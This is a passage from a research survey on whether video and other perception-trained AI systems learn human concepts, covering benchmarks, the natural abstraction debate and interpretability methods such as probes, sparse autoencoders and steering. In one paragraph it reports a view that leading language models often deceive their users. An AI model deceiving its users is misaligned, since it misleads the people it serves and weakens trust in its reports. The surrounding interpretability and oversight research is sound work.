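*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests video generators with prompts adapted from classic psychology experiments, each stopping short of the outcome. In one, a woman reaches repeatedly for a pen under a table while a boy watches, and the test is whether the generated video shows him helping. A multimodal language model marked each video on five yes-or-no points. Over 15 experiments, the best generator, Sora 2 Pro, scored 79.6% and Veo 3.1 scored 72.4%. On simple helping tasks like the pen example, they scored only 62.2% and 48.9%. Each of those two scores comes from nine prompts, so the gap between them means little,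 but neither generator is close to reliable. Human markers were also stricter than the language model about whether the social logic held.

These generators learned from captioned video, so even their successes don't show what a system can learn from video alone. Peng and colleagues left tests of belief out of their main set because such tests don't fit into a five-to-ten-second clip. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Video tests therefore have the least coverage of concepts like belief, which are the furthest from what a camera records.

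Some evidence suggests that systems trained on both images and text are not especially weak at reasoning about intent. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) tested 27 such models, and those that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. On 50 pairs of questions about the same videos, which contrasted physical dynamics with intent, among other things, three models' scores on the two sides differed by 4 to 8 percentage points. With so few pairs, differences of that size could be chance.

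### Which social scenes seem alike

The odd-one-out test works for social scenes as well as objects, and a research group at Johns Hopkins University has run it with the 250 clips. An earlier study, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), used over 350 image, video and language models to try to predict people's ratings of the clips. The language models received only human-written captions. The best predictor was a language model for every social rating, including whether two people were acting jointly and how pleasant the scene was, and an image model for the layout of the scene.

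Leyla Isik, who led the work, said in Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* that the language models may have done better partly because the captions were already quite descriptive. Somebody who captions a clip "friends boxing for fun" has already judged whether the two are angry, which is the hardest question about it.

In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) showed 245 people sets of three video clips and asked them to pick the odd one out, focusing on what the people in the clips were doing. This produced 49,484 judgements. Garcia and Isik trained several networks on 24,096 judgements about 200 of the clips and tested the networks on 368 judgements about the other 50.

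The method, behavioural geometric supervision, adjusts the distances between clips in the network's representation. For each judgement, the penalty is

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

where a and p are the two clips that the person left together, n is the odd one out and d is the distance between two clips. Suppose somebody paired a hug with a pat on the back and left out a boxing match. If the network puts the hug 0.5 from the pat and 0.4 from the boxing, the penalty is 0.3. It reaches zero once the pat is closer than the boxing by at least 0.2. A second penalty, which the program applies less often, compares many distances at once with the human ones. Training changed fewer than 2% of each network's parameters.

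The match score in the table is the squared rank correlation between a system's similarities and people's. It can reach only about 0.213 because people disagree with one another. The odd-one-out score is the share of a system's choices that agree with people's, and guessing gives 33%.

| System | Match before | Match after | Odd one out before (%) | Odd one out after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 | 60.1 | 71.7 |
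| V-JEPA 2.1 (a small version) | 0.058 | 0.165 | 63.9 | 70.7 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 | 63.6 | 74.5 |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 | 66.8 | 64.6 |
| CLIP (images, trained with text) | 0.127 | 0.156 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Best language model, from captions | 0.134 | – | 70.4 | – |

Before the extra training, no video or image network matched people as well as the best language model did from captions. Afterwards, V-JEPA 2 covered about four-fifths of the distance to the ceiling, up from two-fifths, an improvement far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that V-JEPA 2 overtook the language model, because its lead on the odd-one-out score is 1.3 points and the sampling error with 368 judgements is about 2.4. VideoMAE and CLIP got slightly worse on that score.

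To test whether the human judgements had only given the networks information that a caption would contain, Garcia and Isik trained V-JEPA 2.1 in the same way on similarities between captions. Its match reached 0.123, compared with 0.165 after training on human judgements, so people's choices seem to contain information about the scenes that the captions leave out.

The trained network also did better on material quite unlike its training clips. A probe on V-JEPA 2.1 classified the trapezoids in the PHASE animations as friendly, neutral or hostile. Its accuracy was 55% before the network was trained on human judgements and 81% after, compared with about 83% agreement among people. Garcia and Isik call this zero-shot transfer, although the probe itself was trained on 400 labelled animations. It was trained on the same 400 in both cases, so the gain came from training the network on judgements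 about ordinary people in ordinary clips.

Garcia and Isik conclude that the social information was already latent in the video networks and needed only a small signal to organise it. The results fit this conclusion, especially the transfer to shapes without faces. The judgements may also have added information, and giving an untrained copy of the network the same training would show how much. The result is somewhat encouraging for a company that wants its robot to group scenes as people do, because 24,000 quick choices are cheap to collect. But the participants were 19.5 years old on average and came through a single American university's research platform. The clips were also silent and only three seconds long, which is enough to show a hug or a shove but hardly ever a promise, so the result covers only the upper half of the table of concepts.

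### The argument that a good predictor must contain human values

John Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that systems trained only to predict may well learn human values in the process.

1. Imagine a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It can predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so their values must be in the model in the same sense in which they are in the people.
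2. That alone is of little use, since nobody would know which of the molecules to look at. What is missing is a simple embedding, a part of the model that one could point to and say "these are the values".
3. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest has the same problem with trees. Yet real networks that learned without labels often have a single neuron or a single direction in their representation that responds to trees. They can't afford to track molecules, so they use summaries, and "tree" is a good summary.
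4. "Human" is a good summary in the same way. People's values are part of the information in it, much as the branching pattern is part of the information in "tree".

Wentworth estimated that there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he thought there was only a 10 to 20% chance that further training on human feedback would make a system pursue those values. He put the chance of both happening at about 10%.

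Wentworth has since narrowed the claim. In a later comment he said that the 70% had been about the things people care about, and that for those he would now say at least 85%. He is less certain whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures. The essay does say "human values", but anyone who quotes the 70% as the odds that an AI will know what is good is relying on a claim that Wentworth no longer makes with that confidence.

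For example, a robot in the forest might have excellent concepts of a hiker, a broken leg, a dog and a shed, all of which people care about. It could still have nothing that corresponds to the judgement that a broken leg is worse than a burnt shed, or that harm to the dog falls somewhere in between.

The argument is also stronger for systems that predict further ahead. A system that predicts what people will do over years needs to represent much of what they want. One that predicts the next 16 seconds of a walk needs to predict that the hiker will step around a puddle, but has little need to represent her views on honesty.

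### The case against

Some people doubt that every capable learner would find the concept of "good". A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* traces human moral instincts to our history as intelligent primates who live in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On that account, people of all cultures share an idea of good, but intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might have a different one.

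Another commenter objects that instincts and concepts are separate things. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, yet they have both concepts. This seems right. A system wouldn't need a primate's feelings to learn what primates mean by "good", though it would need to observe them a great deal. So the argument from our history gives little reason to doubt that a system that learned from millions of hours of human life would share our concepts. It gives rather more reason to doubt that an agent that learned in a simulator with no people in it would.

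The other main objection is that a system can contain information without having the concept. Wentworth's molecular model is his own hypothetical example. In a real case, the network that predicted planets' positions accurately did so without finding the law of gravity. A video model could likewise predict that people queue, apologise and return lost wallets from how such scenes look, without forming any summary of what the people involved think they owe each other.

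A similar dispute is going on about language models. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange between the AI safety writers davidad and Gabriel Alfour, davidad argues that the leading models grasped a natural abstraction of good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, reports that davidad now thinks such models would be unlikely to kill everyone if scaled up to superintelligence. Alfour replies that neither people nor machines have found any such abstraction, and that the models' moral answers change with the wording of the question. Davidad accepts that the models often deceive their users, but compares them to a student who has understood calculus and still makes mistakes in the exam.

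Davidad argues that the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning practically all human concepts and then correcting them. This is plausible for a system that reads everything people have written, but the argument carries over poorly to systems trained on perception without text, which have no such store of concepts to correct.

### Evidence that would separate the views

These views predict different results in experiments that a laboratory could run now, so researchers can make progress without settling what goodness is.

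The four-clip design of IntPhys 2 would work for testing the concept of consent. A man points at a woman's bicycle, and she either nods or shakes her head. He rides off on it, and she either waves or runs after him. Waving fits the nod, and running after him fits the refusal. As with the rolling ball, a model that merely finds one outcome harder to predict will score 50%. A model that scores well above that has connected the refusal with the protest, which is part of what people mean by consent. It might still mistake a nod made at knifepoint for consent, so the test should include such cases.

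The number of labelled examples a probe needs would help to distinguish a network that has a concept from one that merely contains the information. If the network has a simple embedding of consent, a simple probe should learn to find it from perhaps 50 clips of borrowing and stealing, and should then also work on clips of people felling trees on someone's land or treating a patient. If the information is scattered, the probe will need thousands of clips or will fail in the new settings. An untrained copy of the network gives the baseline, and a language model working from captions shows roughly how much it helps that people have already sorted the events into words.

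Researchers could test the argument from history by training one copy of a system on human video and another on a simulated colony whose members raise all their young in common. If "agent" and "reaching for" come from the structure of the world, both copies should learn them. If the second copy could also learn "fair" or "consent" from as few human examples as the first, that would be strong evidence that these concepts are natural abstractions. If it needed many more, the concepts would more likely depend on the history of the creatures observed, though the comparison would have to allow for the first copy having seen more people.

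Wentworth distinguishes values from the things people value, so a test of values has to include trade-offs. A laboratory could show people from several countries a broken leg, a dead dog and a burnt shed, ask which is worst, and train a small probe on some of the answers. A system may group the three exactly as people do and still not help predict how people rank them. Disagreement among people limits how accurately their rankings can be predicted, as disagreement among foresters does for trees. If people in different countries agreed little, there would be less of a single set of human values for any system to find.

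## Finding a concept inside the system

An inspector who wants to know whether a forestry robot has noticed the hiker behind a pine could look inside the robot's network. If the robot ran on a language model, she could start from the word "person", because the model can produce that word and something inside it must lead there. A perception-trained system gives her no such starting point. V-JEPA 2, for example, outputs only lists of unnamed numbers, so she has no word or picture to work from. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that researchers can check that V-JEPA 2 does well on a task and still not know which physical concepts it encodes.

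She can work towards the concept in four steps, each with its own choices and its own way of going wrong.

| Step | What to choose | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe | The layer, the kind of probe, the penalty on large weights | An untrained copy of the network scores nearly as well |
| Extract features without labels | How many features, and how few may be active at once | Random features look just as meaningful |
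| Change a feature | Which directions to change, how far, and what to measure | A random change has the same effect |
| Name the feature | Examples, or a match with a language model | The name fails on new clips picked to test it |

### Training a probe

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, the probe computes

p = w · h + b

and reports a person when p is above zero. The inspector labels perhaps 2,000 clips, uses most of them to fit the weights w and the constant b, and tests the probe on the rest.

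A concept is often easier to find in an intermediate layer than in the last one. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 to tell possible from impossible IntPhys clips. The probes' accuracy was near chance (50%) in the first layers, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, and fell again towards the output. The jump appeared in three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAEv2, but not reliably in the smaller VideoMAEv2 models. In simulated clips of one rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from early layers, but its direction only from the point of the jump onwards.

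*Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) probes generators such as Cosmos with an empty prompt, because a text prompt can reveal the answer. It also probes V-JEPA 2.1 after every block.

Untrained networks can do well on probes, as they can on similarity scores, so the inspector should train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Suppose the probe is right on 91% of clips with the trained network and 78% with the copy. The copy's score might be that high because hikers mostly appear on well-lit paths. Training then closes (91 − 78) / (100 − 78), or 59%, of the gap between the copy's score and a perfect one. Mahner and colleagues ran the same kind of check on 79 vision designs. Untrained networks shared some structure with one another when they processed the same pictures, but it was very different from the structure that trained networks share.

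Another baseline is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which give it nothing real to learn. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports the error of every other probe as a percentage of this baseline's error. At 100%, the world model's representation has not helped the probe predict the labels.

The penalty on large weights looks like a technicality, but it can decide whether the probe finds anything the network uses. An ordinary probe minimises its squared error alone. Ridge regression minimises

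Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the true label and λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), the probes without a penalty fitted the labels best, yet changing the network along their directions barely moved its output. Probes with a well-chosen penalty fitted somewhat worse but pointed along directions that did affect the output.

Suppose a network stores "person" twice, once as a large signal that varies by about 10 and contains some noise, and once as a clean trace that varies by about 0.01 and that later layers don't use. A probe trained without a penalty on its weights will read the trace, because it is cleaner, using a weight of about 100. Reading the large signal takes a weight of about 0.1. Penalizing squared weights makes the trace's penalty a million times as large as the signal's.

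Testing on new data exposed the problem in the language model Llama 2, but not in a second test system, built around a random process with hidden states. There, the useless probe's error on new data was still less than a tenth of the useful probe's (0.00043 against 0.0049).

### Extracting features without labels

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. An inspector who never trained a probe for "dead branch about to fall" will not learn that the robot has such a concept. Sparse autoencoders start from the other end. They rewrite h as a sum of a few features out of a long list:

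f = max(0, A h + a)  and  ĥ = D f + d

Here f holds the strengths of the features, each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts A, D, a and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so each clip has only a few active features. This requires no labels. The inspector chooses λ and the total number of features. With too few features, people and posts may share one because both are upright. With too many, "person" may split into separate features for people seen from the left and people in the rain.

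The results can mislead, because among thousands of features some will look meaningful by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones whose feature directions stayed frozen during training. On the language model Gemma 2, the ordinary ones reproduced 85% of the variation in h and the frozen ones 43%, but their best single features for detecting a concept were 72% and 67% accurate, respectively. A feature that detects a concept fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the network's own units. On CLIP, an image model trained with text, some trained features were clearer than random ones at two of the four layers examined, while many at the other two were hard to interpret.

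In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), features from DINOv2, which learned without labels, did competitively at recognising objects in pictures unlike the ones in training. This suggests the features are not just accidents of the training pictures. But Joseph and colleagues note that most interpretability work has been on text and images, because video is larger and harder to handle.

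Engineers can also build the sparsity into a world model from the start. *LpWM* (2026) describes a latent-prediction model that takes the agent's actions as input and represents each scene as a list of numbers, most of them exactly zero. In a simulated world whose rules of motion switch between several regimes, researchers could identify the regime with 94 to 99% accuracy from which numbers were nonzero. In a task with a robot and a cube, the pattern of nonzero numbers tracked contact, after training that also encouraged the pattern to stay steady over time. This is promising because video models have done worst on surprise tests involving contact, though the results come from small simulated worlds.

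### Changing the feature

To find out whether the network uses a concept that a probe can read, the inspector changes the representation and lets the rest of the network run. She can delete a direction w or push along it:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w  or  h′ = h + αw

If the direction represents the hiker, deleting it should change what the world model predicts will happen a second later, and a robot that plans with this model should choose a different path.

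Deleting what a probe finds in a model often has surprisingly little effect on the model's output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves Sudokus and mazes. Linear probes could detect whether the puzzle's constraints held, but deleting the directions they used changed the network's answers about as little as deleting random directions did. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a probe relied on with the features that the model's output was sensitive to. Deleting features in both sets flipped the output far more often than deleting an equal number of features that only the probe used.

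The best evidence for a large video model comes from Joseph and colleagues. Only in layers about a third of the way through the model, they suppressed attention, the mechanism that passes information between blocks of video, so that blocks could no longer draw on their close neighbours in time. Accuracy on IntPhys, which tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, fell from 78.3% to 51.9%. Accuracy at naming objects in still pictures fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%, whereas an edit that simply broke the network would have hurt it much more. So telling possible events from impossible ones depends on local motion processing at that depth.

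They then tried to steer the ball's direction of motion. Pushing along one probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, hardly better than the 90 degrees a random direction would average. When they fitted many probes in turn, each at right angles to the ones before, and pushed along all of them together, the error fell below half a degree. Reading the direction of motion took about 40 to 50 such dimensions, and telling possible from impossible events took about 20. In language models, by contrast, a single direction often controls something as complex as whether the model refuses a request.

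This result shows how widely the network spreads the information. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the information, because the error was measured with probes, and steering the representation along the probes' own directions is bound to change their output. A stricter test would check whether the steering also changes where V-JEPA 2's predictor places the ball.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets that stricter standard for world models that run forward on their own. An edit has to produce the whole intended future, and the result has to differ from the results of no edit, a random edit, or an edit towards the wrong target. The edit should also leave unrelated things unchanged. If the inspector edits the hiker's direction from left to right, the next twenty predicted steps should show her going right and the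 trees staying where they were.

### Names that fit only the examples

After finding a feature that changes predictions, the inspector still has to work out what it stands for. The usual method is to collect the clips on which it is strongest and describe what they have in common. Suppose the top 20 clips all show a person, so she labels the feature "person". If the feature is active on 1% of the robot's footage and people appear in 10%, it is inactive on at least nine out of ten clips with people in them. The feature might instead respond to orange helmets, which most people who work with the robot wear.

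To test a feature's name, a researcher uses it to predict whether the feature will be active on each of several hundred new clips, and writes down the predictions before looking. She includes clips for which rival names predict different results, such as a hiker without a helmet or a helmet on a stump. The failures that matter for safety are those in which the concept is present but the feature is inactive, and these never appear among the clips that activate the feature most strongly.

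Researchers can also name a robot system's features by matching them to the robot's behaviour. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores each feature against events in recordings of that behaviour. This suits a system that outputs movements, because researchers can't check its features against the words they make more likely, as they can with a language model. But people drew up the list of events, so the method will not name anything that its users haven't thought of.

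### Matching without a dictionary

A list of 16,000 features is too long to name by hand. A more ambitious method is to name them all at once, using only how the concepts relate to one another. If a vision model and a language model both place two concepts close together and a third far away, the third concept is probably the same in both models.

In a vision model, three groups of pictures, A, B and C, might have distances of 1 between A and B, 5 between A and C, and 4 between B and C. In a language model, "oak" and "beech" might be 1.2 apart, "oak" and "flagpole" 4.8, and "beech" and "flagpole" 4.1. Matching A, B and C with oak, beech and flagpole gives a total squared error of 0.09. Swapping oak and beech gives 1.49, and making A the flagpole and C the oak gives 17.49. The flagpole is easy to find. The two trees are also matched correctly, but a little noise in the distances could swap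 them.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did this for real models by searching for the assignment π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j))

where X and Y are the two tables of similarities and l measures the mismatch. With ten kinds of object, DINOv2 and a language model matched at 80% accuracy on one set of pictures and 100% on another, against 10% for guessing. The pictures had no captions, and DINOv2 had never seen a word.

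The number of possible assignments rises from 3.6 million for ten concepts to about 8 × 10⁴⁷ for forty. Schnaus and colleagues devised a search whose running time grows with the fifth power of the number of concepts, so forty take about a thousand times as long as ten. They could prove that they had found the best assignment only for up to about forty concepts. The search also has to get very close to the best assignment to be accurate. On a ten-object problem where the best assignment was entirely correct, a method that found it nine times in ten averaged 94% accuracy, while two methods that got stuck at clearly worse assignments averaged 34% and 38%.

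There are two further reasons for caution. First, for the larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues picked sets of objects on which the vision and language models already agreed, and picking them requires knowing the right answers. Second, in most of the tests people had already sorted the pictures into kinds, so the method only had to name groups known to match words. When the groups came from automatic clustering instead, as they would for a system without text, accuracy on ten kinds of object was 51% at best.

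Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, got past the size limit by matching whole collections of single images and captions, with no caption belonging to any of the images:

1. Sort the images into 30 clusters and the captions into 30 clusters, and match the clusters by their distances.
2. Use that rough match to pair images with captions provisionally.
3. Fit the rotation that best carries the images onto their provisional captions.
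4. Pair them again using the rotation, and repeat the last two steps 100 times.

Schnaus and colleagues counted how many wrong captions ranked closer to an image than its real caption. With 10,000 captions, guessing would put 5,000 wrong ones ahead. The method put about 1,540 ahead on average, while CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, put 6 ahead. Across ten kinds of object, the method gave the right name 47.4% of the time. This is enough to tell a street from a kitchen, but Schnaus and colleagues describe the match as coarse, which fits the earlier finding that vision and language models share broad categories but differ on finer ones.

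Their method also gives no warning when it fails. How well it works depends strongly on how similar the two models' layouts are, but measuring that similarity requires the matching pairs that are missing. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that matching one vision model to one language model failed in 68 of 105 attempts, and that the search could give a wrong match a high score.

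They solved this by combining several models. They ran seven vision models on the same images and three text models on the same captions. Because the vision models all saw the same images, they could combine the seven into one shared space without using captions, and they combined the text models in the same way. They then searched for a single match between the two spaces. All 105 attempts succeeded, and the average number of wrong captions ranked above the right one fell from about 1,457 in 10,000 to 99. To detect failures, they compared each match with matches fitted separately for other pairs of models, since incorrect matches are less likely to agree with each other than correct ones.

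A forestry company could use this by running public vision models and the robot's own network on the same footage, then attaching the network to the shared space without writing a caption. But this relies on the other models' structure, so a concept that only the robot has would get the name of its nearest neighbour or no name at all. Even with a good match, average accuracy on ten sets of labelled pictures was 19.6%, up from 10.9%, and it stayed poor for types of aircraft and for traffic signs. All these tests used still images, so it is an open question whether the method can name something like "about to fall".

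### One rotation from words to pictures

A result from November 2026 looks at first like a solution to the naming problem. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the directions inside models that push them towards saying each word. For a word t, that direction is

vₜ = Jᵀ uₜ

Here uₜ is the list of numbers the model uses to score the word at its output, and J describes how a small change at the chosen layer changes the final layer, averaged over many inputs. This gives every word in the vocabulary a direction, computed directly from the model's workings.

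Murphy and Brostow then looked for a rotation R that maps one model's directions onto another's, minimising Σ ‖R aₜ − bₜ‖² over a set of words the two models share. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so if one fits, the two models arrange their words in nearly the same shape but with a different orientation. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on others.

In one test, researchers subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant" in Llama 3.1, which was trained only on text. They rotated the result into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and added it to the model's representation of the left half of an image showing two dogs. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across 24 such pairs and four language models, it named the new object in the changed half 92% of the time. It did so 0.05% of the time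 without the change, and never with a rotation fitted on scrambled words.

The edit partly works by making the new name more likely regardless of the picture. The same edit produced the new name 38% of the time when the photograph showed something unrelated to either object, and 26% of the time on a plain grey image. But the rate was much higher on matching photographs, and only the edited half changed. This is good evidence that a language model's word directions mean much the same thing inside the vision-language model.

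Qwen3-VL is an easier case than V-JEPA 2. It learned from pictures and text together, so words had already shaped how it represents images. It also has a vocabulary, which Murphy and Brostow need to compute the directions and to fit the rotation on shared words. And it answers in words, so anyone can check whether the edit worked.

Rotated directions from language models still worked in image classifiers that had learned 1,000 human categories as bare numbers, without text, but the effect was only 23% of what the classifier's own direction achieved. From classifiers to language models, it was 20%. Two-thirds of the effect on classifiers also went to closely related categories, so a push towards one breed of dog raised several. The agreement disappeared with DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learned without labels. These models scored 0.140 on shared neighbours, below the 0.174 of a baseline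 with random layers.

Schnaus and colleagues could match DINOv2's representations of pictures to words using the distances between the representations. DINOv2 therefore arranges pictures much as a language model arranges words, but nothing in it pushes it towards outputting a word, because it never had to produce one. V-JEPA 2 never had to produce words either, so the rotation method is probably of little use for it until somebody attaches an output that people have labelled.

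### AlphaZero and the concepts people lack

The methods so far look for human concepts. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it is a good test of whether a system that never learned from people has human concepts, and of what happens when it has other concepts.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network for a broad range of human chess concepts at different depths and points in training. The published version concludes that probes could accurately predict many of these concepts from the trained network, although nothing in training rewarded human-like play. A method that split the network's activity into parts without using labels also found several parts that people could interpret, so the evidence doesn't come only from probes trained to find specific concepts. The network learned the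 concepts in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* quotes the researchers as saying that piece value came first, followed by a burst of opening knowledge.

Finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero supports the idea that different learners converge on the same concepts, but chess makes convergence more likely. AlphaZero receives the board already divided into squares and kinds of piece, while a video system has to identify objects itself. AlphaZero also plays the same game with the same goal as people do, and any strong player needs to know that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

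Convergence may also decrease with depth. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its strong play. They call the deeper representations alien. That may be right, but the deeper layers might also encode the concepts in a form that the probes don't detect. Probes on V-JEPA 2 also do worse near the output.

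Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't know. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it searched and rejected, and looked for directions in its network that separated the two. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes how they filtered the candidates. First they kept only directions that they could teach to another copy of the network by showing it example positions, which removed 97.6%. Then they removed directions that already appeared in human games, which cut 27.1% of the remainder and left about 17 of every thousand candidates.

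The learner in the test that produced the 97.6% figure was a network, so the figure does not show that people couldn't understand that share of AlphaZero's ideas. Many of the candidates may not have been concepts, only directions that happened to separate a few lines of play.

Four grandmasters then worked through positions that illustrated the surviving concepts and AlphaZero's moves in them. All four became better at solving such positions, though the group was small and practice on unusual positions could account for some of the gain. The study is still the clearest case so far of people learning a concept that was found inside a network and that no human had taught it.

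The grandmasters learned the concept from example positions, although nobody had a word for what those positions had in common. This is encouraging for anyone inspecting an AI system, since it shows that people can learn a concept that has no name. But the teaching relied on some of the best players in the world and a game with clear right answers. A forester watching clips that illustrate a robot's unnamed concept would have a much harder time knowing whether she had understood it.

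How often a system's concepts will differ from human ones probably depends on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, suggests that concepts of everyday things such as dogs and tables won't get stranger as systems improve, because there may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people already use. It predicts that theoretical concepts will get stranger, as they did in physics after the ancient Greeks, and that systems will invent special-purpose concepts nobody has needed before. On this view, people should still be able to recognize a robot's concepts of "person" and "trunk", but might not recognize those it uses to predict the force a storm puts on a leaning pine.

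### Can anyone read the whole world model?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that reading a learned world model is a workable approach. A critic suggested that once people had mapped such a model, they could run a system's behaviour forward inside it and screen out anything that ended in mass death. Byrnes answered by describing a world model with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. One connection might record that a certain make of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody could tell that by looking at it. A plan in this model would be a list of a few thousand nodes, and Byrnes asks how anyone could tell from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people.

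He adds that a useful system would keep learning. He estimates that a human-like mind edits its world model about five times a second, or 432,000 times a day. At one minute per edit, checking one system's edits would take 900 inspectors working eight hours a day, and a competitor who skipped the inspection would be far ahead.

Simulating a plan's outcome makes the problem smaller, because the inspector has to identify only the outcomes she cares about and can ignore details such as hubcaps. But the simulation produces another list of unlabelled nodes, and she still has to know which of them mean that people have died.

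*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* takes the opposite view, arguing that perfect access to what a system knows would be enough to make it safe, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque, mainly because people could then direct it towards the things they care about. It also argues that such access is achievable. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, the parts of a world model will be concepts that people recognise. And since planning and every other part of the system must be able to look up any fact, the facts should all be stored in one consistent format, so working out that format would make all of them readable.

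The results from V-JEPA 2 count against the claim about format, at least for today's systems. A network with one shared record of how things move should use it to judge whether a motion is possible. But Joseph and colleagues found that the dimensions for motion and those for judging possibility hardly overlapped. Only 7 to 13% of one set projected onto the other, no more than random directions would. The essay describes a similar problem in language models. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about Rome still left out the tower. The essay explains this partly by suggesting that a unified world model may become useful only at higher levels of ability. That could be true, but then the argument offers little help with existing systems.

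Matching methods can identify many concepts at once. Yin and colleagues fitted one match that worked for 21 pairs of models, and Murphy and Brostow's rotation also worked on words that were not used to fit it. Byrnes therefore overestimates the labour when he pictures somebody labelling ten million nodes one by one. Naming the concepts accurately is harder. An automatic method that got 99% of the names right would still leave about 30 wrong in a plan of 3,000 nodes, and current methods for systems without text are far less accurate than that.

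How much this matters depends on what the inspector needs. Byrnes seems right that reading everything a constantly learning system knows is out of reach for now. But a small team could check in weeks whether a frozen video network has a usable representation of "person", by probing it, editing it and searching hard for cases where the label fails. They would have to repeat the check after every update.

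## What in training brings a system's concepts closer to ours

If the check fails and the forestry robot's network has no usable representation of a person, its builders can change what the training error measures, what the sensors record, what they reward the robot for, and how much information they supply through labels, human judgements or text. Some of the easiest changes have had the largest effects.

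### A ball that pixel error barely counts

A ball 10 pixels wide and 10 high covers 100 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 frame, or 0.15%. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the ball differs from the background by 0.5, and training penalises the average squared error. A network that paints background in place of the ball has an error of 0.5² × 0.0015, or about 0.0004. Being wrong by 0.02 at every pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, gives the same error. Training therefore rewards a slightly better shade of grass as much as finding the ball, even though most people would watch only the ball.

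Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, hid balls with a radius of 4 to 32 pixels from trained video networks and checked whether each network's prediction for the hidden region was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. VideoMAE, which learned by filling in missing pixels, kept almost no trace of the ball. A version of Cosmos that predicts the next piece of compressed video kept a stationary hidden ball in its predictions for more than two seconds, but not a ball carried off inside a moving box.

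Compression can remove the ball even earlier. One unit of that Cosmos model's code covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 10-pixel ball fills less than half of it. When Bordes and colleagues had Cosmos redraw a clip it had just received, a small ball faded after a few frames although it was still in plain view. They suspect that the compression drops small objects, but call this speculative. The model's performance may also have suffered because they had to cut the frame rate drastically and because the clips were unlike its training data.

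Pixel error also handles uncertainty badly. If a pine is equally likely to fall left or right, the picture with the lowest expected squared error shows two half-transparent pines. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) calls this blurry averaging a long-standing problem of predictors trained on pixels. Diffusion generators avoid it by sampling one of the possible outcomes.

### LeCun's case for latent prediction

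Yann LeCun concludes that predicting pixels is the wrong task. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese version of his September 2026 keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV, gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. What it films next depends on whether someone outside the picture walks in, which the current frame doesn't show. An encoder trained by latent prediction can drop such details and keep the structure that is predictable and useful for planning.

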